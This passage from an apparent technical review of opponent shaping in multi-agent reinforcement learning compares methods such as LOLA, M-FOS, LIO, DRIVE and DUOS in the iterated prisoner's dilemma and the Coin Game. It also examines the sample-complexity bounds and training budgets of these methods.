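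The mixed pairs provide a better answer. A naive learner has no intrinsic reward, so its dilemma is unchanged, yet it still learns to cooperate with a Reciprocator. In the game's own payoffs, the Reciprocator earns at least as much as a naive learner against every opponent in the round robin, and 0.95 more per round when the opponent is a naive learner. A designer who cared only about those payoffs would have good reason to choose the Reciprocator over a naive learner. M-FOS would earn still more against either of them, but only a designer who can reset the opponent can use it.

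The objection does apply to the Reciprocator's own conduct. Its cycles in sampled play show that the game's reward pushes it towards exploiting a cooperative partner and that the intrinsic reward pushes it back. LOLA agents cooperate without an intrinsic reward. The score of two Reciprocators in the Coin Game is therefore evidence about agents with an intrinsic reward for reciprocity, but it provides little evidence about whether purely self-interested learners would cooperate.

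### Other ways to keep score

Lerer and Peysakhovich's approximate Markov tit-for-tat is a precursor of the influence balance. At each step, their agent estimates how much its partner gained by departing from the cooperative policy and adds that gain to a running total. When the total passes a threshold, the agent plays its selfish policy long enough for the partner to lose more than it gained, then returns to cooperation.

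In the Coin Game, two such agents scored 63 points each, close to the 68 of unconditional cooperators. Against a selfish agent, they scored 16 points less than a selfish agent would have, while unconditional cooperators scored 58 less. When Lerer and Peysakhovich had one player always use this strategy and trained a selfish learner against it, the learner learned to cooperate. The debit uses a fixed standard of cooperation, so a reliable partner stays in good standing and the Reciprocator's cycle doesn't occur. But the designer must decide in advance what counts as cooperation and train policies for both players before the game starts.

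*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) removes the need to see the opponent's rewards. The agent learns to predict how the opponent will respond to each of the agent's actions. It evaluates the outcome twice with its own Q-function, once from its own position and once as if it were in the opponent's place. Adding the second value, multiplied by a weight α, to the first gives a cooperative policy, and subtracting it gives a hostile one. The agent switches between the two policies according to how the opponent behaves.

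If this agent considers only the immediate payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma and expects its opponent to cooperate, cooperating is worth −1 − α to it and defecting is worth 0 − 3α. The cooperative policy therefore cooperates if α exceeds 1/2. Morri and colleagues found that one such agent could lead standard learners to cooperate, even while both were still learning. The method doesn't need access to the opponent's rewards because it assumes that the opponent has the preferences the agent would have in its place. The payoffs need not be equal, but both players must have the same actions and rank the outcomes in the same way. So far, the method covers only two-player games.

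*Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) rewards an agent for influencing other agents' actions, without using their rewards. The agent compares another agent's action probabilities, given what it has just done, with the average of those probabilities over everything it might have done. The reward is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The agent can calculate it from a learned model of the other agents' behaviour.

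Jaques and colleagues tested this reward in two apple-collecting games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent leaves the orchard to clean a river. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples remain nearby, so greedy picking can destroy the supply. Groups with the influence reward collected more in both games. In one run, an agent learned to move only when it was going for an apple, so the others could find out from its movements about apples they could not see.

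This reward depends on the size of a change but not its direction. Suppose an opponent cooperates 90% of the time after the agent cooperates and 10% after it defects. If the agent does each equally often, the opponent cooperates 50% of the time on average, and both actions earn the same influence reward. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that the reward does not depend on whether anyone benefits, and Jaques and colleagues warn that influence may be uncooperative. Value influence avoids this problem by measuring the effect on returns, which requires more information.

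Inequity aversion uses everyone's rewards in a simpler way. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, subtract a penalty when an agent earns less than others, which resembles envy, and another when it earns more, which resembles guilt. With two players, an agent that receives r₁ while the other receives r₂ learns from

r₁ − α · max(r₂ − r₁, 0) − β · max(r₁ − r₂, 0),

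where α is the strength of envy and β the strength of guilt. In longer games, the formula uses running totals that fade over time, since players rarely earn rewards at the same moment.

In groups of five, guilt helped most in Cleanup, where it made free-riding less attractive. Envy helped most in Harvest, where agents could fine one another, and a single envious agent was enough to improve the result. The best values overall were 5 for envy and 0.05 for guilt.

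Those values do not resolve the prisoner's dilemma, in which a defector earns 3 points more than the cooperator it exploits. Guilt reduces the defector's payoff from 0 to −3β, which falls below the −1 for mutual cooperation only if β exceeds 1/3. Envy makes matters worse by reducing the exploited player's payoff from −3 to −18. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) tried these values, and pairs of agents did not cooperate. Even an agent with enough guilt restrains only itself, and Zhou and colleagues point out that it has no means of regulating a partner that lacks the same guilt.

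### Paying or penalising the other agent directly

The Reciprocator gives the extra reward to itself and acts on the opponent only through ordinary moves. Lee and colleagues group it with a method that lets agents reward one another, because both shape the opponent through rewards tied to its returns. However, letting agents reward one another adds a channel to the game, and it works only if the recipient's program counts those rewards as part of its own.

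The simplest method lets agents give reward to one another as one of their actions. *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lupu and Precup, 2020) tested this with ten agents in Harvest, where agents could also use a beam to temporarily remove one another from the game. Gifts helped the group avoid a long collapse in the apple supply when the giver lost as much reward as the recipients gained. The collapse occurred when there were no gifts and when gifts came from a separate budget.

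The reason was partly accidental. Random exploration forced agents to give away points, so they learned to use the beam to remove others from range and avoid losing points. They were therefore already skilled with the beam when they needed it to limit overpicking. By the end of training, all the agents had largely stopped making gifts because each did better by keeping its points.

In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) explain why ordinary reinforcement learning struggles to teach an agent to reward others. A reward changes the recipient's behaviour only after several learning updates, when the match in which it was given is already over. Their method, LIO (Learning to Incentivize Others), therefore trains a separate network that decides how much to reward each action by another agent. Each training step has four stages.

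1. The agents play a match and receive payments along with their rewards.
2. Each recipient updates its policy on the total.
3. The agents play a new match with the updated policies.
4. Each payer adjusts its payment network to raise its own game reward in the new match, minus a charge for the payments in the first one.

In the last stage, the payer differentiates through the recipient's update to find how a different payment would have changed the new policy. LIO therefore needs much the same access as LOLA. *D3C* (2020) objects that LIO is hard to scale or decentralise because each agent needs every other agent's policy, payment network and return. Yang and colleagues also built a version that estimates the other agents' policies from their actions, but it still needs their observations and rewards, and assumes that they learn by policy gradients.

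Pairs of LIO agents learned to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, and Yang and colleagues prove that they do so when gradients are exact. In Cleanup, one of two agents cleaned the river, while the other collected nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Against a naive learner in the prisoner's dilemma, however, the LIO agent defected while its partner cooperated. The partner loses 1 point by cooperating, so any reward above 1 point is enough to make it cooperate, and its cooperation is worth 2 points to the LIO agent. The naive learner gives no reward in return, so the LIO agent has no reason to cooperate.

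Altmann and colleagues' DRIVE, the newest of these methods, calculates incentives from differences in reward. An agent that has just done at least as well as it expected reports its latest reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own recent average reward minus the reported reward. With two players, the first agent adds this difference to its reward and the neighbour subtracts it from its own.

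When a defector regularly exploits a cooperator, the defector sends 0 and the cooperator replies −3 − 0 = −3. The exchange changes the defector's reward from 0 to −3 and the cooperator's from −3 to 0, so each player now does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. The designer doesn't have to set the size of the payment. Altmann and colleagues prove that this incentive remains if all rewards are multiplied by the same positive number or shifted by the same amount. When they varied the rewards in this way during training, DRIVE agents kept cooperating except for brief dips when the payoffs came close to zero, while LIO did worse in most of the games.

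DRIVE explicitly changes the dilemma, and the change works only if agents participate honestly. A defector that sends no message keeps its 0, and its partner keeps −3. Altmann and colleagues argue that staying silent brings no lasting advantage because the agent gives up the benefits of the exchange. But with only two players, sending a message can only lower a defector's own reward, so a self-interested agent that can choose when to send one would learn to defect without sending any.

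## Training against a varied population and acting on one's own experience

A meta-game method depends on which learners its designer puts in the simulator. Weis and colleagues argue that if the training partners are varied enough, ordinary reinforcement learning produces shaping and cooperation without special shaping mechanisms. Lee and colleagues keep a special learning rule but find it through training. Once trained, the agents in both papers act only on their own record of play, without seeing the other agent's parameters, policy, rewards or learning rule.

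### A pool of learners and random policies

Weis and colleagues trained agents on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. They added 2 to every payoff in the original table, so mutual cooperation earns 1 per round and mutual defection earns 0. Each learning agent is a recurrent network that reads the whole game so far. It plays half of its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed memory-one policy with five probabilities drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The agent isn't told which kind of partner it has and must infer this from the moves.

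Training against the random policies does not teach an agent to cooperate directly, because on average they cooperate as often after a defection as after a cooperation. An agent that made the same move against all of them would therefore do best to defect. An agent that identifies its partner can do better by cooperating with the few policies that reward cooperation and defecting against the rest. Training against this pool therefore favours agents that adapt within a single game. This is in-context learning, in which the network's behaviour changes as the game's history grows, while its weights stay fixed.

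### Two training algorithms

The first algorithm, advantage actor-critic (A2C), is a standard policy gradient method. An agent trained this way is a naive learner with a memory.

Weis and colleagues designed the second algorithm, Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), for this setting. It is built around a sequence model that learns to predict the next observation, the next reward and the agent's own next action. The model serves as both a simulator of the game and a record of how the agent usually behaves.

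1. Train the model on 200,000 games between random memory-one policies.
2. Before each move, simulate the next 15 rounds inside the model for each possible action. The average return gives an estimated Q-value, Q̂.
3. Choose action a with probability proportional to p(a | h) · exp(βQ̂(h, a)), where h is the history and p is the model's prediction of the agent's own action.
4. After 20,000 games, retrain the model from fresh weights on all the games so far. Repeat for 30 phases.

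Weis and colleagues set β to 0.01. At this setting, an action worth 10 points more over the simulated rounds has its odds raised by only about 10%, so one phase changes the policy slightly. Retraining makes the improved behaviour the new prediction, so the changes add up over repeated phases. The simulated partner reacts to the agent's moves, so Q̂ includes the partner's adaptation within the game. It does not include changes in the partner's weights, which neither algorithm predicts.

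### Cooperation and two ways to lose it

With both algorithms, the learning agents came to cooperate with one another (results averaged over ten random seeds). Weis and colleagues then made two changes to the training, and each led to mutual defection.

In one test, the agent received a label at the start of every game. The label gave the partner's exact probabilities if the partner was a random policy, or a row of zeros if it was a learner. In the other test, the researchers removed the random policies from the pool, so learners met only learners. For PPI, they also replaced the first 200,000 games with games of purely random moves.

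The result with labels is more informative because the agents still met the same partners in the same proportions. A likely explanation is that the label lets the network keep separate policies for random partners and for learners. The policy for learners then trains only against learners, as it does when the pool contains no random policies. Without a label, the habit of adapting to random partners carries over into games between learners.

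The second test changes both the pool and the early training data for PPI, so either change could explain PPI's result. A2C also ended in defection, and it has no such early training, which suggests that removing the random partners is enough to cause defection.

### From extortion to cooperation

Weis and colleagues take their explanation of why a habit of adapting should lead to cooperation from Meulemans and colleagues, who worked it out for memory-one policies with exact gradients. The explanation has three steps, and both papers tested each step separately.

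**Adaptation makes an agent vulnerable to extortion.** A naive learner gives in to extortion over many updates. To find out whether an in-context learner can adapt within one game, Weis and colleagues trained a PPI agent only against random policies, then tested it against fixed strategies. The agent settled on the best response to each strategy before the game ended.

**Agents can learn to extort adaptive opponents.** Meulemans and colleagues trained agents against naive learners, and the agents found policies close to Press and Dyson's extortion formula, even when they started from constant defection. Weis and colleagues froze their adaptive PPI agent and trained a new agent against it. The new agent forced the PPI agent into unfair cooperation and earned about 0.9 per round, slightly less than it would have earned from mutual cooperation, so both agents still had something to gain.

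The same experiment with A2C is harder to interpret. The new agent received a reward of about 1.25 per round, which is more than it would get from mutual cooperation, but its play followed an irregular pattern. Weis and colleagues suspect it had found a complex adversarial strategy against that particular network.

**Mutual extortion turns into cooperation.** Weis and colleagues took two agents that had learned to extort and trained them against each other. Cooperation rose during each game as each agent adapted to the other's extortion, and the weight updates then reinforced that cooperation. Meulemans and colleagues saw the same change with exact gradients.

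For example, the extortionate policy from the first section cooperates with probability 5/7 after the other player cooperates and never after the other player defects. Two copies playing each other soon end in mutual defection. But each has a reciprocity of 5/7, so a unit of extra cooperation lowers a player's payoff by 1 and brings back 2 × 5/7, or about 1.43. Each player's own gradient therefore favours cooperation.

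The gradient formula of Wolfe and Plotkin gives the rest of the path if both players take small naive steps. The probability of cooperating after a defection rises first, since defections are all that either player sees. This lowers each player's reciprocity to about 0.6, still above the threshold of 1/2. The probability of cooperating after the other player cooperates then climbs to 1. The players end up cooperating in every round, with a policy that would cooperate after nearly 30% of defections. Neither player needs a shaping term for this last stage, because the other's extortion already makes cooperation worthwhile.

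With harsher extortion, the move toward cooperation can stall. If each player demanded ten times the other's gain, reciprocity would start at 4/7. As the players became more forgiving, it would fall to 1/2, where cooperating more no longer benefits them, and they would cooperate in only about one round in six. The third step is therefore a tendency that depends on where the agents start.

### Why the mixture matters

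In a mixed pool, an agent gains by extorting partners that adapt, which pulls it away from constant defection, and also by cooperating with partners that extort it. When Meulemans and colleagues trained learning-aware agents only against one another, the agents stayed in mutual defection.

Mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium once naive learners join the pool. Meulemans and colleagues calculated the gradient for an agent that always defects and found that it would change only one of the agent's five probabilities, the chance of cooperating after it has defected and its partner has cooperated. Raising that probability rewards a naive learner for cooperating, so the learner cooperates more. A memory-one agent cannot tell naive learners from learning-aware agents, so it rewards learning-aware agents too. In the experiments, agents that started from almost constant defection quickly learned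 to shape naive learners and somewhat later learned to cooperate with each other.

Tit-for-tat is not an equilibrium in this pool either. Agents that start with tit-for-tat move to a policy that shapes naive learners faster, although they still cooperate fully with one another.

The same account explains why LOLA agents cooperate even though each wrongly assumes the other is naive. LOLA simulates a naive learner that starts from the real opponent's parameters. After one or two simulated steps, this learner still plays much like the real opponent, so the agent learns to shape a naive learner and to respond to another shaper at the same time. Meulemans and colleagues tested a version of LOLA with up to 20 simulated steps. With many steps, the simulated learner no longer resembled the opponent, and the scores of LOLA pairs fell.

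A new naive learner trained against the fixed policy of one of these agents was drawn into unfair cooperation, so the agents had been trying to extort each other rather than simply defecting. Adding the ordinary gradient against the real opponent improved their scores. Looking further ahead can therefore hurt a pair of shapers if their forecasts no longer match the opponents they actually face.

### How far the evidence goes

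The evidence for the three steps is strongest for PPI, where each experiment starts from the agents that the previous one produced. With A2C, pairs of extorters moved towards cooperation at first, but some later returned to defection, depending on the random seed. Weis and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. In the full mixed pool, where A2C did reach cooperation, games from early in training were consistent with the three steps. Agents of both kinds tried to extort each other in the opening rounds and cooperated more later, and they mostly defected against random partners that did not reciprocate.

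There has been little replication outside this line of work. The two papers share several authors, and when Lee and colleagues reconstructed COALA-PG, they did not reproduce the cooperation that Meulemans and colleagues had found in sampled play.

Weis and colleagues also prove that, under standard continuity assumptions, PPI has resting points at which small changes cannot improve any agent's predictions of the games its own policy produces. If the predictions are perfect, each agent is playing a best reply to its own model. But the model may still be wrong about moves that nobody makes. For example, two agents that always defect could each wrongly predict that cooperating would bring no reward, and never cooperate to test the prediction. The theory therefore does not rule out mutual defection, and the evidence for cooperation comes from the experiments.

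Variety can also help agents that infer nothing about their partners, as it did in Wolfe and Plotkin's populations with varied step sizes. Every population they simulated first stopped forgiving defections, and the outcome then depended on how much reciprocity was left. Varied step sizes also let cooperation recover after a disturbance. Wolfe and Plotkin prove that this recovery is impossible when all the learners have the same step size.

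### DUOS: a learned update rule

An in-context learner carries its learning procedure in the memory of the network that plays the game. In DUOS (Discovered Update Rule for Opponent Shaping), Lee and colleagues use separate networks for playing and learning. An inner network holds the current policy, and a meta-network updates that policy after each match. The approach comes from single-agent reinforcement learning, where update rules found by training have outperformed rules designed by hand.

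After a match of 20 rounds, the meta-network receives a summary of each of the five memory-one situations:

- the share of rounds the agent spent in it,
- how often the opponent chose each action there,
- the agent's current probability of each action,
- the agent's average reward there.

It also receives the agent's own payoff table and the average reward of the match, and its memory lasts for the whole lifetime. For each situation, it outputs a number between −1 and 1, which the program adds to the log-odds of the agent's choice. Adding 1 raises a probability of 50% to about 73%. The program then adjusts the weights of the inner network until its policy matches the new log-odds.

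The meta-network stays fixed after training. Each lifetime starts with a random policy, so anything the agent learns about its opponent comes from applying the rule.

#### The lifetime objective

A training lifetime has 100 matches. Lee and colleagues average the value of the agent's policies over the first 10, 25, 50 and 100 updates, then take the mean of those four averages. This gives the starting policy about 16 times as much weight as the last one, so a learning rule scores well only if the agent learns quickly and doesn't get worse later.

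Because this objective counts the whole lifetime, the agent benefits from influencing its opponent, as in the meta-game methods, even though the objective has no explicit term for shaping. In the first stage of training, 40% of the weight goes to lifetimes against a copy of the agent, 40% to lifetimes against naive learners, 10% to lifetimes against opponents that almost always cooperate, and 10% to lifetimes against opponents that almost always defect.

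#### A gradient without differentiating through learning

DUOS improves the rule by treating each policy change as an action and learning by trial and error which changes increase the lifetime return. Differentiating that return through every update by both players would be more direct, but over a long lifetime the gradients can explode, because each learning step may amplify a small earlier change.

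1. Start four lifetimes with the same two initial policies and the same opponent.
2. After each match, add random noise to the changes that the meta-network proposes.
3. For each noisy change, add up the weighted value of all later policies in that lifetime. Call this total G, and let b be the average of the same total in the other three lifetimes.
4. Move the parameters η of the meta-network along (G − b) · ∇log P(change | history).

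This is a likelihood-ratio gradient, the same principle as in ordinary policy gradients. Here P is the probability of the noisy change under the current rule, and the gradient is with respect to η. A change becomes more likely if it leads to a better future than in the other three lifetimes. The opponent's learning affects G, but the program never has to differentiate that learning.

#### Training against exploiters

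A rule that does well against naive learners may have weaknesses that a cleverer opponent could exploit. Lee and colleagues therefore add six rounds of training based on policy-space response oracles, a method that keeps adding opponents trained to beat the current agent. In each round, they freeze the rule and train a new network, the exploiter, to maximise its own lifetime return against the rule. The exploiter receives DUOS's exact policy before each match. The rule then trains further against a pool with 30% of the weight on exploiters and the rest on copies of the rule, naive learners and fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat.

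Lee and colleagues measured the effect by training a fresh exploiter against the rule and calculating how much more it earned than a standard strategy would have. In matching pennies, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the extra training reduced this margin from 0.376 to 0.144 per round, and the margin fell in all ten runs. In the prisoner's dilemma, it went from 0.106 to 0.078, a difference too small to distinguish from noise.

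### The frozen-policy control

In the prisoner's dilemma, DUOS and a naive learner both start by cooperating in about half of the rounds. By the last of 50 matches, the naive learner cooperates in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%. A fixed extortionate policy can also make a learner cooperate, so this result alone does not show that DUOS's own learning matters.

Lee and colleagues therefore replayed each lifetime using DUOS's final policy from the first match. The same naive learner, starting from the same policy, was cooperating in only 14.1% of rounds by the end. DUOS earned 1.37 per round in the last match, down from 4.39 in the original run. The learner's cooperation must come from how DUOS changes its policy over the lifetime, first encouraging cooperation and then taking advantage of it.

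The control is limited because a policy that rarely repays cooperation is unlikely to teach cooperation. It shows that the sequence of policies matters, but a fixed schedule that did not respond to the opponent might have worked as well on this learner.

DUOS's behaviour with other partners suggests that it is unlikely to be following a fixed schedule. With copies of itself, the same rule reached mutual cooperation in 93.4% of rounds over the lifetime and 99.8% at the end. Rules from separate training runs cooperated similarly. The naive learner in the test also took steps 2.5 times as large as any in training, so the rule tolerates some change in how its opponent learns.

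In self-play, training credits both copies with the average of their two returns, a shared reward like the one in Best Response Shaping. The learners of Weis and colleagues each trained only on their own reward, so their cooperation is better evidence about self-interested agents than the cooperation between copies.

### Where the learned rule stops shaping

The Coin Game has too many states for the rule to set a separate probability in each one, so Lee and colleagues gave DUOS a different form of update for this game. The rule sorts each step into one of nine scenarios, according to whether each player last picked up its own coin, the other's coin or none. For each scenario, it outputs a multiplier between −1 and 1, which scales that scenario's part of an ordinary policy gradient. If the multiplier is 0, the agent learns nothing from those steps, and if it is negative, their contribution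 to the update is reversed.

With every multiplier at 1, the update is exactly REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient method. After training, the multipliers lay between 0.99 and 1.00, so DUOS had learned to update almost exactly as a naive learner does.

Lee and colleagues suggest that the form of the rule caused the failure. In the matrix games, DUOS can directly raise the probability of any response, whereas here it can only speed up, slow down or reverse the changes its own rewards would produce. But when they trained the same form of rule in self-play alone, its copies earned 0.075 per step, about the same as M-FOS agents from the self-play curriculum, while copies of the original Coin Game rule earned 0.014. Multipliers can therefore support cooperation between copies that share credit, so the mix of training partners probably contributed to the failure. It remains unclear whether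 any choice of multipliers could shape a naive learner.

Transfer between small games worked better. The prisoner's dilemma rule had not been trained on Chicken or on Stag Hunt, a game in which two players do best by hunting together but hunting alone is risky. Copies using the rule still earned 2.92 per round in Chicken, where full cooperation earns 3, and 3.79 in Stag Hunt, where it earns 4. However, rules trained on each game scored higher against other methods.

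### Whether privileged access has only moved into training

Neither agent needs privileged access in the real game, but perhaps only because its designer used that access earlier. This objection is largely correct for DUOS.

| | During training | In the real game |
|---|---|---|
| Agents of Weis and colleagues | Random policies as partners, other learners, own rewards | Moves and own rewards so far |
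| DUOS in matrix games | Exact values calculated from both players' policies, opponents restarted from the same point, shared credit in self-play | Moves and own rewards in each match, own payoff table |

The agents of Weis and colleagues need less. They learn from their own rewards in sampled games, and no program has to reset a learner's weights, because an in-context learner starts each game with no memory of earlier ones. This would not be true of a partner that remembered earlier games.

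DUOS may not require exact values. In the Coin Game, Lee and colleagues replaced them with average rewards from 512 parallel games. However, DUOS failed to shape any other agent in that game, so the experiment provides no evidence that it can discover shaping from sampled rewards.

Moving the access into training still makes a practical difference, as it does for meta-game agents that practise on simulated learners. In the real game, DUOS requires only its opponent's visible moves. Using the information during training is therefore, by itself, a weak objection to a method meant for real opponents.

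The more serious difficulty, which meta-game methods share, is that the training partners are only stand-ins for the real opponents. DUOS continues to change its policy in the real game, but it does so by a fixed rule that it cannot correct for an opponent that learns in an unfamiliar way. The tests with faster naive learners and separately trained copies cover only modest differences. Weis and colleagues measured cooperation between agents that had trained in the same pool, so their results don't show how those agents would treat a learner from outside it.

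An agent can avoid this dependence by learning about its actual opponent during play, as Morri and colleagues' agent does. That agent needs no population of practice partners, but it relies on its opponent ranking the outcomes as it does, an assumption that neither DUOS nor the in-context learners make explicitly. It also makes its early mistakes against the real opponent, whereas an agent trained against a population makes them during training.

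## How many samples the meta-game really costs

An agent that trains in advance needs a lot of simulated play. Zhou and colleagues argue that learning the dynamics of a meta-game takes an exponential number of samples, which would make M-FOS and related methods impractical in all but the smallest games. They rely on a theorem that Fung, Wan and colleagues proved for a simplified version of M-FOS in *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024).

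### R-FOS: the meta-game as a table

M-FOS chooses a policy for each match and learns from the returns of whole lifetimes. Its policies vary continuously, but the best-known guarantees on sample complexity cover problems with finitely many states and actions. Fung and colleagues therefore built R-FOS, which makes the meta-game finite.

1. Write each player's policy as a table of Q-values, with one entry for every action in every state of the underlying game. Scale the rewards so that every entry lies between 0 and 1.
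2. Lay a grid with spacing λ over all possible tables, and treat each table as if it were a nearby grid point.
3. Let a meta-state be the grid point for both players' last tables, and a meta-action the grid point for the agent's next table.
4. Use R-MAX, an algorithm for finite problems, to learn which meta-action to take in each meta-state.

The opponent is a naive Q-learner that updates its table after every match.

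R-MAX counts how often it has tried each meta-action in each meta-state. Until a pair has had m trials, the algorithm assumes that the pair yields the highest possible reward forever. After that, it uses the average reward and the observed frequency of each next meta-state. It then computes the best policy for the resulting model. Following this policy leads either to a high actual reward or to a pair with fewer than m trials, so the agent explores without a separate exploration rule.

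Suppose that the meta-game has X meta-states and Y meta-actions, which makes XY pairs. For each pair, the agent must estimate the probabilities of X possible next meta-states, so m grows in proportion to X and the total number of trials in proportion to X²Y. The full guarantee is that, with high probability, the agent's policy falls more than ε short of the best one in at most about

X²Y / (ε³(1 − γ)⁶)

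matches, leaving out constants and logarithms. Here γ is the discount factor of the meta-game.

### Where the exponent comes from

The exponent comes from the grid. If each entry of a table can take k values, a table with d entries has kᵈ grid points. This formula is not exponential in X or Y.

Fung and colleagues give one bound for each version of M-FOS, since one version takes the players' policies as input and the other takes past play. In these bounds, d is the number of states in the underlying game times the number of actions, and n is the number of players.

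| | Meta-state made of policies | Meta-state made of past play |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-states, X | (2√(nd)/λ + 1)ⁿᵈ | dⁿʰ |
| Meta-actions, Y | (2√d/λ + 1)ᵈ | (2√d/λ + 1)ᵈ |
| What raises the exponents | More states, actions or players | The same, and longer play |

In the last column, h is the number of steps in the record of play, up to a whole lifetime. The record needs no grid because moves are discrete, but the number of possible records grows exponentially with the length of the record. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, one match of 20 rounds gives an X² of 10⁸⁰, and a lifetime of 50 such matches gives 10⁴⁰⁰⁰.

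### The bound for the prisoner's dilemma

The version that reads policies gives a smaller number. A memory-one policy covers five situations with two actions each, so d is 10 and the two players' tables have 20 entries in total. With a grid size of 0.5, the bound is as follows.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-states, X | (2√20/0.5 + 1)²⁰ = 18.9²⁰ | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| Meta-actions, Y | (2√10/0.5 + 1)¹⁰ = 13.6¹⁰ | 2 × 10¹¹ |
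| X²Y | | about 10⁶² |

The bound also depends on the required accuracy and the discount factor. M-FOS uses a discount factor of 0.99 in the meta-game, so the highest possible value is 100. If the agent may fall short of the optimal value by 10, accuracy and discounting together multiply the bound by another 10⁹.

Lee and colleagues trained M-FOS on the same game with 1,024 updates of 4,096 lifetimes each. That is about 4.2 million lifetimes of 100 matches each, or 420 million matches, fewer than 10⁶² by a factor of more than 10⁵³. When they checked their implementation with the original payoffs, M-FOS earned about −0.48 per round against a naive learner, slightly more than the −0.51 in the original paper.

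### Why the bound does not settle the matter

The theorem gives an upper bound on the number of matches R-FOS needs to meet the guarantee. R-FOS may need far fewer, and the bound does not apply to other algorithms. Showing that the meta-game itself requires exponentially many samples would take a lower bound, a number of samples below which every algorithm must fail in some game. Fung and colleagues do not prove one, and they analyse only the shaping of a naive learner, not self-play. Zhou and colleagues' criticism of meta-game methods in general therefore goes beyond the theorem they cite.

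Much of the figure of 10⁶² comes from the counting method. The formula covers a ball large enough to contain every table, although the entries only range from 0 to 1. A grid with a spacing of 0.5 needs only the values 0, 0.5 and 1 in that range. With three values per entry, X²Y falls to 3⁵⁰, about 7 × 10²³. M-FOS also describes a policy in this game by five probabilities, not ten Q-values. With three values for each probability, X²Y is 3²⁵, about 8 × 10¹¹, which is only some 2,000 times the number of matches that M-FOS used. The count still grows exponentially with the number of situations, but with five situations the exponent is small.

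A coarser grid lowers the sample bound but weakens the guarantee. The theorem allows an additional error of Kλ/(1 − γ)², where λ is the grid size, γ is the discount factor, and K is an unspecified constant that depends on how sharply the meta-game responds to small policy changes. With a grid size of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.99, this error is 5,000K. Since no policy can be worth more than 100, the guarantee is empty unless K is below 0.02. If K is 1, reducing the error to 10 requires a grid size of 0.001, which raises the sample bound from 10⁶² to 10¹⁹⁶.

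The proof also assumes that a small change in the players' tables causes only a small change in the agent's reward. A Q-learner that always takes the action with the highest Q-value violates this assumption, because a tiny change in its table can reverse its move. The opponent in the paper's experiment chose its moves this way.

M-FOS uses a neural network instead of the table. R-MAX treats every grid point as unrelated to its neighbours, so a trial against one policy provides no information about an almost identical one. A network applies what it has learned about one policy to similar ones. However, M-FOS lacks R-MAX's guarantee, and its results against LOLA depended on the choice of optimiser.

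The gap between the theorem and practice is even wider in the Coin Game. On a 3×3 board, two players and two coins can be arranged in 6,561 ways, and each player has five moves in the version Lee and colleagues used. At a grid size of 0.5, the bound for an agent that reads past play is about 10⁹⁸⁰⁰⁰ matches. The bound is this large mostly because of the number of meta-actions, since R-FOS chooses a complete table with 32,805 entries for every match. M-FOS instead outputs a short list of numbers that adjusts its playing network. It trained on 1,000 lifetimes, each with 512 parallel games of 16 episodes, totaling 131 million steps.

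### The matching pennies experiment

Fung and colleagues tested their theory on one-shot matching pennies, where each match is a single round and the game has one state and two actions. Even for this small game, the version that reads policies did not fit in memory. With a grid size of 0.1, for example, the formulas allow 2.8 million meta-states and about 860 meta-actions, so a table with a value for each pair could need 2.4 billion entries.

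They therefore tested the version that uses past play, with two simplifications. The agent saw only a window of the last h steps, and its meta-action was a single choice of heads or tails instead of a Q-table. With two players and two moves each, there are 4ʰ possible histories in the theory. The bound depends on the square of that number, so it grows by a factor of 16 with each step added to the window.

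The experiment used windows of 2, 3 and 4, with three random seeds. The paper's text lists four convergence points for these three windows: roughly 16³, 16⁴, 16⁴ and 16⁴ episodes. Taken literally, the number of episodes rises sixteenfold once and then stays the same, which does not match the prediction. The list may contain a misprint, since 16³, 16⁴ and 16⁵ would match it exactly. The paper treats the results as consistent with the theory.

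The paper presents the experiment as evidence that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of states and actions in the underlying game. Even a perfect match would be weak support, because the experiment varied only the window. The simplifications also removed the grid, which is the source of the exponent when the agent reads policies.

The remaining growth comes largely from the algorithm. R-MAX has to try both moves m times after every history before it uses its estimates, and a longer window creates more histories. Each run's length was also fixed in advance at 10 × m × the number of meta-states, so agents with longer windows had longer runs.

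A longer window does not make the opponent harder to shape, because an agent that can see four steps could ignore all but the last two and earn as much as an agent with a window of two, using the same number of samples. The experiment therefore measures how quickly R-MAX fills its table, and gives little evidence of how many samples a learner that generalizes across histories would need.

### What the methods used in practice

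The table uses Lee and colleagues' appendices to compare actual training budgets for one training run of each method on the prisoner's dilemma.

| Method | Lifetimes | Matches | Rounds played |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-FOS | 4.2 million | 420 million | None, since a formula gives the returns |
| SHAPER | 10 million | 500 million | 10 billion |
| COALA-PG | 384,000, each with 16 parallel copies | 123 million | 1.2 billion |
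| DUOS, training the rule | 1 million | 102 million | 2 billion |
| DUOS, training the exploiters | 3.7 million | 369 million | 7.4 billion |

The DUOS figures assume, as the description of the method implies, that the program trains on four types of opponent at every step and tests each random change to an exploiter in both directions. Under these assumptions, the exploiters use more than three times as much play as the rule they are meant to strengthen.

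The four methods' total match counts are within about a factor of four of one another, but the work in a match differs. M-FOS evaluates a formula for each match, so its returns contain no chance variation, whereas SHAPER has to estimate its returns from sampled rounds. If an M-FOS agent also sampled, with 20 rounds per match, it would play 8.4 billion rounds, and it might need more matches because of the noise.

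These numbers are budgets that researchers chose, and the methods may need more or less. For SHAPER, *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* lists 5,000 generations of training on the prisoner's dilemma, but the program's configuration files specify 1,000. Lee and colleagues used 1,000, and their SHAPER agents fell slightly short of the score they had set as the test of a successful reproduction. Training for 5,000 generations would have taken 50 billion rounds.

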